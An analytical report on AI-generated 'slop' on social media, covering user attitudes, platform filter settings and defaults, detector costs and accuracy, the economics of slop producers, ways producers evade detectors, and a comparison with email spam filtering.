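In November 2025 the photo-sharing app BeReal surveyed 2,555 Americans aged 13 to 28. According to Net Influencer's *Half of Gen Z Says AI Harms Social Media Experience, Survey Finds*, 47% said they disliked AI-generated content and preferred human-made material. Another 22% didn't mind AI content if it was labeled, and only 5% found it interesting and creative. BeReal competes with the big platforms by promising authenticity, so it stood to benefit from this result.

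The research company GWI found a more even split, with 31% of TikTok users liking a piece of content less if it were AI-generated and 24% liking it more, according to EMARKETER's *As genAI content increases, TikTok adds filter for AI-weary users*. The other 45% apparently have no strong view. In a survey described in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), about a third of people were similarly indifferent to AI music, although opinion had become more negative over the previous months.

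No platform seems to have published how many people have changed its AI setting, so the best figures come from outside tools. Pangram's extension had 20,000 users in November 2026, according to its Chrome store listing. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that the company's monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later. Many of them are presumably teachers and editors who check documents, not feeds. The growth is fast, but the numbers are tiny beside the platforms' hundreds of millions of users.

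A comparison on Bluesky gives a rough idea of how much effort matters. Within days of Attie's launch, about nine times as many users had blocked its account as had apparently liked the AI Imagery Labeler after more than a year. Anger at a new product may have inflated the number of blocks, but blocking also takes only a couple of taps, far less effort than finding and setting up a labeler.

### Why so few people use the controls

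TikTok's slider is four menus deep, under Settings > Content Preferences > Manage Topics > AI-generated Content, according to Quartz. Pinterest's is under Settings > Refine Your Recommendations > GenAI Interests. Neither control appears beside the video someone is watching. On platforms with no such setting, avoiding slop takes "dedicated effort", according to *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* (Egbon, 2026).

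Many people also steer their feeds in their own ways. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants described deliberately lingering on posts, liking them, following accounts or refreshing the feed to show the platform what they wanted. Twelve had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One man took breaks from an app and saw fewer unwanted recommendations when he returned. So a count of people who use the settings will miss some of the most dissatisfied users, because they have left the platform.

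Users also need to be able to check that a control works. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, had ten people compare three versions of a tool for building Bluesky feeds, each with more controls than the last. The extra controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. Whether people could check the results and fix mistakes mattered more. The sample is very small, but the finding suggests a problem with any slider that doesn't show which posts it removed.

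Finally, people may watch things they say they dislike. In Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026), 30% of social media users said entertainment made them stop scrolling, 26% named educational value and 20% visual quality, while only 17% named the creator's personality. Someone who sincerely prefers human-made videos could still watch an entertaining AI-generated cat story to the end. A recommender that learns from viewing time will then recommend more like it.

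### What a default would change

Because so many people are indifferent or unlikely to open a menu, the default setting largely determines how many feeds a filter reaches. A rough illustration using GWI's figures assumes that the 31% who like AI content less want a filter, the 24% who like it more don't, and the rest keep the default. It also assumes that only one in five people with a preference ever changes a setting. The last column shows the average synthetic share across all users if every feed starts at 50% synthetic and the filter hides 90% of synthetic posts and 1% of human ones.

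| How the platform offers the filter | Users with the filter on | Average synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Off until the user finds it | 6% | 47% |
| On until the user switches it off | 95% | 11% |
| The app asks everyone, and the indifferent decline | 31% | 37% |

The one-in-five figure is a guess, but the default would matter a great deal if the share of people who change it were anywhere near that low. With the filter off by default, four-fifths of the people who want it would go without, and with it on, four-fifths of the people who enjoy AI content would lose most of it. Asking people a single question when they open the app, whether they want the filter, would serve both groups better. The platform could ask again after a few months, when people had seen what their choice did.

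### What platforms gain and lose from slop

Most large platforms show advertisements, so they earn more when people stay longer, whether people or AI made the videos. Many also sell or promote tools for making AI content, and some earn commissions on products sold through their sites. 404 Media's *AI Slop*, a page that collects its coverage, includes a July 2026 investigation of a company that used AI-generated presenters to sell supplements through TikTok's shop. A filter that hid such videos could reduce TikTok's commissions as well as viewing time.

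Quartz, however, argues that feeds full of synthetic filler make people scroll less, trust less and post less. It gives no figures, though the interviewees who abandoned repetitive feeds show how this could happen. The damage is clearest on Pinterest, where people save pictures to copy them. Hairstylists, florists and wedding planners have had to warn clients that the AI-generated styles they bring in are impossible to reproduce. If users can't make what they find on Pinterest, they have less reason to go there.

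Advertisers also have reason to worry. In Sprout Social's survey of more than 2,000 users in the US, the UK and Australia, 28% said that unlabeled AI-generated content put them off a brand more than anything else, according to EMARKETER's *Hiding AI use is brands' biggest social media sin*. It was the most common answer, five points ahead of engagement bait. This finding is about what brands themselves post, so it doesn't show that an advertisement suffers from appearing next to someone else's AI video.

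Platforms may lose less viewing time to filters than they fear. In the browser experiments on political content, re-ranking either had no significant effect on the time people spent or changed it by about 20 seconds a day. Those experiments didn't remove synthetic media, so a platform would have to test that itself.

### Do platforms hold back filters to protect their AI products?

Barrientos argues in *AI Slop* that platforms could easily let users hide AI content, since they already detect it well enough to label it. According to Barrientos, they refuse because a "no AI" button would reveal how much synthetic content they carry and undermine the generation tools they sell.

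Meta fits this account best. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated videos, which soon had about 2 million daily users, according to EMARKETER. Meta's Instagram also labeled the smallest share of test files in Indicator's spring 2026 audit, at 14%. YouTube fits too, because its owner, Google, makes video generators. Barrientos reports that YouTube's support pages advise people who dislike synthetic videos to press "dislike" in the hope that the recommender learns.

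But TikTok has its own AI video tools and still built a slider. Canva sells image generation but now lets customers switch most of it off. Pinterest is a weaker counterexample, since it has less at stake in generation than Meta does and misleading pictures hurt it more.

LinkedIn had offered AI writing tools for years, but in May 2026 it announced that it would discourage AI content in the name of "keeping conversations real". 404 Media reports that the writing assistant is no longer built into the post button, but according to ThePrint, LinkedIn renamed its "Write with AI" button "enhance post" and still offers the help. LinkedIn seems to have decided that too much AI text hurts its feed, without giving up the product that helps people write it. Snapchat's Spotlight rule is a similar compromise because it exempts videos edited with the company's own AI tools.

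Moving from labeling to filtering is also harder than Barrientos suggests. The article credits platforms with "military precision" but also says that detection tools score under 80% in independent studies. In Indicator's audits, most platforms missed a third or more of the test files. Someone who pressed a "no AI" button and still saw AI videos all day would reasonably feel cheated, so even a well-meaning company has reason to promise only "less". An optional filter that catches half of the synthetic posts is still worth offering, because it is useful to people who know its limits.

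How a company makes money seems to predict its behavior at least as well as whether it sells AI tools. Deezer, Medium and Substack depend on people paying for music or writing, and all three have restricted AI content or helped users identify it. Canva also relies on paying customers. CJR reports that Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, warned of "a race to the bottom" on platforms that reward fakeness. A subscription service has to persuade customers to keep paying, whereas an advertising platform can profit from a video even if the viewer regrets watching it. These are only a few companies, though, and TikTok and Pinterest both rely heavily on advertising.

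### Payments to creators

Platforms also encourage slop by paying creators based on how many people they reach. In November 2025, 404 Media blamed the "perverse incentives" of these programs for foreign accounts that posted divisive content about American politics for money. Creators paid by the view have the same incentive to post fifty low-quality videos on any subject instead of one good one.

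Some companies limit these payments. Snapchat's Spotlight and Medium's paywall exclude wholly AI-generated work, and Deezer withholds royalties on fraudulent streams.

A payment rule can work where an optional filter fails because it doesn't depend on users finding a setting. If 6% of viewers used a filter that caught 90% of synthetic videos, producers would lose only about 5% of their views. A platform that used the same detector to refuse payment could withhold most of what it pays for those videos. It would also take income from people whose own work the detector wrongly flagged, so the rule would need the same safeguards as a filter that is on by default.

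### The cost of checking one person's feed

An outside filter maker has to pay for detection, and its bill depends on how much its users scroll. Suppose someone sees 500 posts a day, and 100 of them are longer than Pangram's 50-word minimum and average 150 words. Pangram charges developers $0.05 per 100 words and bills a 150-word post as 200, according to Adi (2026), in *Pangram pricing in 2026*. Each post therefore costs 10 cents, and a month of them costs

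100 posts × 30 days × $0.10 = $300

That is 15 times the price of Pangram's own $20 subscription. Other detectors are far cheaper. AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing* lists 20 million words, 6,600 image checks or 13,300 seconds of video for $100. At that rate, the same month of text would cost $2.25, but a cheaper detector is not better value if it wrongly flags many more people.

The table applies these prices to text, 250 pictures a day and an hour of short videos a day. The last column shows how many subscribers, on average, would have to share each verdict to bring the cost down to $20 per subscriber.

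| What the filter checks | Price list | Monthly cost for one user | Subscribers per verdict needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 text posts a day | Pangram | $300 | 15 |
| 100 text posts a day | AI or Not | $2.25 | 1 |
| 250 pictures a day | AI or Not | $114 | 6 |
| One hour of video a day | AI or Not | $812 | 41 |
| The first 3 seconds of each 15-second video in that hour | AI or Not | $162 | 9 |

Video is by far the most expensive medium to check, and so much slop is video. Checking only the first few seconds of each clip cuts the cost by four-fifths, but a producer could evade the filter by opening with real footage.

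Pangram's subscription doesn't cover this much material either. As of November 25, 2026, $20 a month bought 300,000 words, 600 images or 50 minutes of video, according to Dupple. The person in the example would use up the image allowance in less than three days and the video allowance in less than one. Text may be an exception. In a version of *Pricing* from before its latest model, Pangram promised that paid plans would scan social media posts automatically "without using credits". If that still applies, a Pangram subscriber pays $20 for text scanning that another filter maker would have to pay Pangram $300 to provide.

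A small competitor could therefore hardly build a rival extension on Pangram's service unless it negotiated a much lower price. Pangram has discounted for volume before, on an older price list that fell from 5 cents a query to 1 cent for heavy users. At 1 cent a post, the $300 bill would drop to $30. The service also limits requests to five a second, or 432,000 a day. Unless verdicts were shared among users, that would serve at most about 4,300 people like the one in the example, and fewer in practice because many of them would be scrolling at the same time.

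The cheapest approach is to filter by existing labels instead of trying to detect synthetic media. The browser extension described in Unslop's *AI Slop Statistics 2026* (2026) hides videos and posts on YouTube and Facebook that already carry an AI disclosure. It needs no paid service, but like any filter that relies on labels, it misses synthetic media that isn't labelled.

### Sharing verdicts between users

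A filter doesn't need to check the same post twice. It can store each verdict and reuse it when another subscriber sees the post, a technique called caching. If n is the number of posts a person sees in a month, c is the price of a check and k is the average number of subscribers who see each checked post, then

monthly cost per user = nc / k

Usage data suggest that caching could make a text filter affordable, because new subscribers add to the cost only when they see posts that nobody else has seen. According to Cui, GPTZero's extension scanned 43 million distinct posts between February 23 and October 31, 2026. Checking them all at 10 cents each would have cost $4.3 million, or about $520,000 a month, which about 26,000 subscribers paying $20 a month each would have covered. GPTZero's real costs were presumably much lower because it runs its own detector.

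Caching works best for viral posts and worst for comment threads and small professional circles. It also requires the extension to check each post with a central server, so the filter maker could learn what its subscribers read. With caching, a single wrong verdict hides an artist's picture from every subscriber, though a correction spreads just as fast if someone reports the error.

Platforms have the greatest advantage because they can check a post once, at upload, for their entire audience. TikTok users upload more than 100 million pieces of content a day. If all of them were videos and TikTok paid AI or Not's price to check three seconds of each, it would spend about $68 million a month. That is 7 cents for each of a billion users, compared with $162 for one person who has every video checked separately. A platform would pay far less than list price, so the cost of detection is a weak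 reason not to offer a filter.

### Who could pay for independent filters

Subscriptions make filter makers accountable to their users. A New York Times reporter, in an article republished by The Star as *I tested a popular AI slop detector. It felt empowering*, compared detectors to antivirus software and suggested they could become just as common. Pangram, the detector tested, never misjudged text in dozens of tests but caught only 14 of 21 fake images. It missed three and would not scan the other four. Pangram has since released a new image model, which scored 99.96% in the company's own test, according to Kasahara (2026) in *Introducing Pangram Image 1.0*.

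A company that sells protection from slop has a conflict of interest, because it benefits when people think slop is everywhere. It may also be tempted to flag too much, because its subscribers notice misses more easily than false alarms. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says the company treats a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round*). Taken literally, this means flagging a text only when the probability that it is AI-generated exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. That is a sensible rule for protecting writers, and outsiders could test whether the product follows it.

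Pangram is unlikely to earn most of its income from readers' subscriptions. If all 20,000 users of its extension paid $20 a month, Pangram would receive $4.8 million a year. Investors valued the company at $250 million in December 2026, about 52 times that amount, and presumably expect most of its income to come from schools, publishers and platforms. Heer (2026), in *Pangram Announces a Round of Fundraising Led by Andreessen Horowitz*, objects that the same investment firms profit from AI and from the remedy for the problems it creates. These investors might not want a filter so effective that it hurts companies that sell generators. But they would also lose money if customers stopped trusting the detector, and Heer gives no evidence that they have influenced it.

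**Advertising** would keep a filter free for people who won't pay $20 to avoid a mild annoyance. But the filter maker would earn more when people scrolled more, as the platforms do, and it would need a policy on AI-generated advertisements. A browser extension that reads every post also collects information that advertisers would value. Pangram states in its store listing that it doesn't sell user data to third parties outside approved uses, a promise that would be harder to keep if advertisers were its main customers.

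**Platform fees** could pay for checking at upload, which is the most efficient kind. But the filter maker could become reluctant to embarrass its customer. LinkedIn accounted for 62% of the posts that Pangram flagged in its July report, according to ThePrint. A company that depended on a contract with LinkedIn might not have published that figure. The platform would also decide what to do with the results, as Substack does when it lets writers switch off scans of their posts.

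**Public money** would suit filters that can't make a profit, such as volunteer labelers or a free detector that runs on people's own computers. But a government that funds a filter could pressure its makers to hide the government's critics, and a change of government could end the funding. Governments could more safely pay for shared resources, such as open detectors and independent accuracy tests, and let users choose what to hide.

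## How producers of synthetic media respond

A working filter reduces the number of views that producers of synthetic media get. Whether they give up, ignore the filter or try to get past it depends largely on how they make money.

### Who makes slop and how it pays

Many producers rely on volume. Most of their videos flop, but each costs so little to make that a few hits can pay for the rest. Stanusch and colleagues, quoting journalists, call this a "brute force" attack on the platforms' algorithms. Li and Banks mention one hit, an AI-generated saga about a jilted ginger cat, with 186.5 million views.

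Other producers earn commissions on sales. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published in July 2026, describes how creators sold a supplement brand called Rosabella through TikTok's shop. One of them, Harry Chang from New Zealand, explained the process in a YouTube video. Chang copied a script from another account, changed some of it, generated two women and a voice with commercial AI tools, and combined them in an ordinary video editor. The result got 1.3 million views. It earned Chang $67,420, according to the title of the YouTube video.

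That is about 5 cents a view. People who teach others how to get rich have reason to show off their best result, so the average Rosabella video probably earned far less. But one such hit pays for many failures. A job advertisement linked to the brand was for someone who could produce ten AI videos a day. If that person earned $200 a day, the money from Chang's hit would cover about 3,400 videos.

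Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, said in a promotional video that the brand had paid creators over $400,000 in the previous month. In February a competitor, Humann, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, alleging that it coached creators to make videos with fictitious AI-generated doctors. Ambrosia replies that Humann has no facts showing that Ambrosia induced the creators' conduct.

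Similar marketing is common. Dupré (2026) reports in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* that weight-loss trackers, AI companions and "wellness" services advertise on TikTok with synthetic images of crying women. According to 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, some brands publish hundreds of AI videos a month, which saves them money on creators' fees and free samples.

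Music fraud doesn't need human listeners. According to prosecutors in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, Michael Smith of North Carolina bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had bots play them billions of times on streaming services. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. According to Music Business Worldwide, Smith estimated that the bots could generate 661,440 streams a day at the peak, for over $1.2 million a year, which works out to about half a cent a stream.

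*A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI* (Neumeister, 2024) reports that Smith needed many songs to keep the fake streams from raising alarms. Across 200,000 songs, 661,440 streams a day averages about three plays per song. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, and in October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (US Department of Justice, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). A filter for listeners could not have reduced this income, because the streams came from bots, which don't use filters.

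### A model of the producer's profit

The following simple model uses invented dollar figures to illustrate how much a filter hurts producers who need human viewers.

profit per item = V × r × (1 − u × d) − c

If a producer earns a fixed amount per view, a filter that catches 90% of the producer's items cuts revenue by 4.5% when its users account for 5% of the views those items would otherwise get, and by 90% when everyone uses it.

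Suppose an item would earn $10 from 2,000 views at half a cent each. The table compares a mass producer who spends $1 per item with a careful creator who puts $9.60 worth of work into each AI-generated item.

| Share of views from people who filter | Revenue | Mass producer's profit | Careful creator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | $9.00 | $0.40 |
| 5% | $9.55 | $8.55 | −$0.05 |
| 50% | $5.50 | $4.50 | −$4.10 |
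| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | −$8.60 |

A filter that covers 5% of views may work very well for its users, but it takes only 45 cents of the mass producer's $9 profit. An item stops being profitable when

u × d > 1 − c / (V × r)

As c approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches 1. Only a nearly perfect filter that nearly everyone used would then make production unprofitable.

The careful creator has a small profit margin, so the same 5% filter is enough to cause a loss. Someone who works hard on AI-generated history videos might therefore quit before the people who mass-produce fake kitten rescue videos, which would make the remaining synthetic media worse on average.

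Producers could also go back to making things by hand. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a formal model of creators' choices, treats AI as a technology that reduces the human production cost to a fraction δ and may raise or lower quality. With a filter added to that setup, and equal quality, AI remains the more profitable choice as long as the filter takes away less revenue than AI saves in costs:

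V × r × u × d < (1 − δ) × h

where h is the cost of the human-made version. If that version costs $6 and the AI version costs $1, AI saves $5. A filter with a 90% catch rate would have to cover more than 56% of views before the producer did better without AI.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that every view is worth the same. If a person who filters is worth m times as much to the producer as another viewer, the share of revenue lost is

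d × u × m / (u × m + 1 − u)

If 5% of viewers use a filter that blocks 90% of a producer's content, the producer loses 4.5% of revenue when all viewers are worth the same, but 19% when each filter user is worth five times as much as any other viewer. The larger loss might occur if the first people to use filters were also unusually wealthy. The opposite seems more likely for supplements. Chang uses elderly-looking presenters because older buyers find them credible, and someone who has turned on an AI filter is presumably unlikely to buy from a fake doctor. If filter users are worth a fifth as much as other viewers, the loss is under 1%.

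Losing a few early viewers to filters could also mean that a producer loses many later ones, because a recommender may try a new video on a small audience and spread it further if they respond well. But people who filter are the most likely to swipe away from slop. Hiding a video from them could improve the average response among its viewers, and the recommender might then promote it more.

Producers can also make more items. A producer who loses 4.5% of the revenue from each item can restore the total by making 4.7% more items, and people without a filter will see the extra ones. Offsetting a 90% loss would take ten times as many items, and if all producers tried this, they would compete for the same limited viewing time.

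Platforms can reduce r directly by refusing to pay. Gao and colleagues found six platforms that restrict earnings from AI-generated content. Three of them, Medium, Pixiv and Reddit, prohibit such earnings. They found no platform that let creators appeal these decisions. A ban on payments per view wouldn't affect Rosabella's creators, who earned commissions, so TikTok would have to keep such videos out of its shop.

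### Getting past a filter

The model also assumes a fixed catch rate, but producers can try to lower it. In the example, getting past the filter is worth 45 cents per item when the filter covers 5% of views and $9 when it covers all of them. A little-used filter may therefore keep working because few producers bother to evade it, although it will still catch less if they are trying to evade the platform's own detector.

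The easiest response is not to disclose that the media is synthetic. Indicator analyzed promotional campaigns with over 2 billion TikTok views and found widespread violations of disclosure rules, which suggests that AI labels may be unreliable when they depend on uploaders' honesty. Provenance metadata often disappears even when no one tries to remove it.

Producers can also mix human and AI work until the correct label is unclear. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) gave such music its own category in a test set of 361,166 tracks for music detectors. They had an AI model remix human compositions, following suggestions from 31 professional musicians. 凤凰网科技 reports the reverse order at one marketing team, which tests ideas with AI and then gives the successful ones to human creators. A filter for synthetic media should let the human version through, even if it makes the same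 sales pitch.

Producers can evade filters that judge whole accounts by replacing the accounts. 404 Media asked TikTok about an account that used AI-generated pictures of North Korea to sell an anti-aging supplement, and TikTok deleted the account. Several days later the reporter saw another account with the same type of content, including a video with more than 3 million views. If a producer opened a new account every ten days and a labeler took five days to recognize each one, half the posts would get past the filter.

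Replacing an account is harder for producers who want TikTok to pay them, because its rewards program requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to Li and Banks. This difficulty may help explain the Brazilian marketplace for monetized TikTok accounts that Indicator found in 2025.

### How far detectors degrade

Researchers often measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-made one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

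*Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to make ChatGPT's answers sound more human. Light rewriting made the texts easier to detect, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own. Heavy rewriting reduced the share of synthetic texts caught by the most fragile detector from 99.5% to 67.5%. If half of a feed were synthetic before filtering, that drop would raise the synthetic share after filtering from 0.5% to about 25%, even if the filter removed no human texts. The most resistant detector's AUROC fell by only 0.028 on one of the two datasets.

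New language models can defeat an old detector even when nobody has disguised their output. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared texts from US federal agencies with AI versions of the same content. On versions by 2026 models, the detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human text as more machine-like. On versions from "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get past detectors, a general-purpose model called Jev had an AUROC of 0.864. This was at least 0.18 higher than three dedicated detectors, but Jev also classed 24% of the human originals as AI.

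However, humanizers damage the text. Each of the 11 commercial tools in the audit changed or dropped at least one checkable detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained such details. This would worry a careful writer, but probably not someone who uses a made-up doctor to sell supplements.

Ordinary sharing can make AI-generated images hard to detect. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a collection of 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images sent through messaging and social apps two to six times. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that some specialized detectors caught under 1% of the fakes in this collection, while the best general vision model was about 72% accurate. In *DailyBench* (2026), most detectors also got worse as compression increased, but one called FPD held up well.

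*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured the decline on images posted on X. It ran the same detectors and general AI models, without retraining, on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of authentic ones.

| System | Catch rate, early 2023 | Catch rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialized detector) | 75% | 39% |
| BFree (specialized detector) | 71% | 42% |
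| Gemma 3 (general model) | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 61% | 46% |

False-positive rates were fairly stable but high, at about 31% for RINE over the whole period. At its late-2025 catch rate, a RINE-based filter would only reduce a feed from 50% synthetic to about 47%, and 44% of the posts it hid would be authentic.

The test was hard because the images came from posts that X users had flagged as misleading, and the authentic ones were real pictures with false captions. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to better generators, so it doesn't show how much producers gain by deliberately altering their posts.

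### What retraining recovers

Redesigning a detector can sometimes fix a weakness very easily. AI music generators leave peaks at particular frequencies, which depend on the structure of the network and not on the songs it learned from. Changing the speed of a track, as people often do to fit music to a TikTok video, moves the peaks, and a detector may then miss them. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand et al., 2026) cites an earlier detector whose accuracy fell to 1–3% after a simple change of pitch.

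Their solution is to put the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Playing a track α times as fast multiplies every frequency f by α, and

log(αf) = log f + log α

so the whole pattern shifts by the same distance. The detector slides a template along the scale until it finds the best match. Training took under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the detector remained nearly perfect when tracks were faster or slower. It is less robust to changes in pitch alone, so the redesign doesn't solve the problem for every kind of edit.

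Keeping up with new image generators takes more work. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) ordered 36 generators by release date and trained detectors on four more at each step. Their strongest standard detector had an average AUROC of 0.993 on generators it had trained on and 0.946 on the next four, which it hadn't seen. Some of that gap may exist because older generators are easier to detect. A method that reused fewer old images took about 43% as much training as full retraining and lowered performance on the next generators by only 0.9 percentage points on average.

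*AI-GenBench* (2025) reports training times of about 5 to 26 hours on one consumer graphics card. A filter maker could therefore recover much of the loss within days of getting enough examples. Finding and collecting those examples probably takes longer than training. If an important new generator appeared every three months and an update took one month, the filter would be out of date a third of the time.

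These tests don't include producers who adapt to the updated detector. Training on compressed and blurred images helps, but *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) points out that such training can't cover every route an image might take through a social network. Producers can also check posts with a public detector before uploading them, so the free tools that California requires could help both producers and filter makers.

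### Attacks on the filter itself

Producers, or anyone with a grudge, may also attack the people who run a filter or the procedures they use. For slop filters, this risk seems mostly hypothetical so far, perhaps because so few people use them that attackers have little to gain.

Producers can attack a filter by falsely reporting human artists. Volunteers who judge pictures by eye will make some mistakes, and an attacker can multiply these by reporting everything an artist has posted. If the volunteers wrongly judge 2% of human-made pictures to be AI-generated, reports on 200 drawings will produce about four wrong labels, which the attacker can cite as evidence against the whole account. False reports also waste volunteers' time, since reviewing 10,000 of them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. A labeler could give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were wrong, and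 ask artists for sketches before labeling their accounts.

If accounts are cheap, producers could use many of them to vote to clear their own posts. Smith's 10,000 bot accounts could have outvoted the users of almost any community labeler. Counting only votes from established accounts would make this harder, but the trade in TikTok accounts suggests that determined people could buy those too.

Producers might find it simpler to buy the filter, and one Bluesky feed creator already worries about this. Even a very large news feed there earned its owner at most about $3,000 in a year, while Rosabella, by Washenko's account, paid creators over $400,000 in a month. A seller could easily afford an offer that seems generous to a volunteer. The buyer could leave the filter working normally except for their own accounts, and subscribers would hardly notice a few missing labels. Apps could announce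 when a feed or labeler changes owners, but an owner might quietly hand over the password instead. Public labels, like those on Bluesky, at least let outsiders compare one labeler's decisions with another's.

### How far the comparison with email spam holds

Email is a precedent for filtering a flood of cheap material. The large email providers filter spam by default, so u is close to 1 and spammers can't count on most recipients leaving the filter off. Spam persists because sending it costs almost nothing, so a few replies can pay for a huge mailing. Filters succeed mainly by keeping it out of inboxes.

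Email providers also track how much spam comes from a domain or server, so a new sender may have to build up a good record before its bulk mail reliably reaches inboxes. On TikTok, a video can spread because viewers respond to it, even if the account that posted it has little history, so a replacement account is more useful to a slop producer than a new domain is to a spammer.

TikTok may be moving closer to the email model. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that the platform will test a way to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine. A platform could go further and limit the reach of all new accounts until they have a good record, but like an allowlist, that would hurt newcomers.

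Synthetic media differs most from spam in demand. Hardly anyone wants spam, but some people enjoy AI-generated content and would lose it if platforms filtered out all synthetic media by default. Fake doctors who sell supplements are much closer to spam, and few viewers would object to filtering them out by default.

The companies also have different incentives, because TikTok can earn a commission when a fake doctor makes a sale, while an email provider gains nothing from a spammer's sales. But filtering is easier for a social media platform in one respect, because its recommender has to choose among millions of videos anyway and can pass over a doubtful one without deleting it. People expect an email service to deliver every legitimate message.

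Email users can check the spam folder for messages that the filter put there by mistake. Social media feeds generally have no equivalent. With a similar folder of hidden posts, users could correct false positives and help the filter maker find other mistakes.
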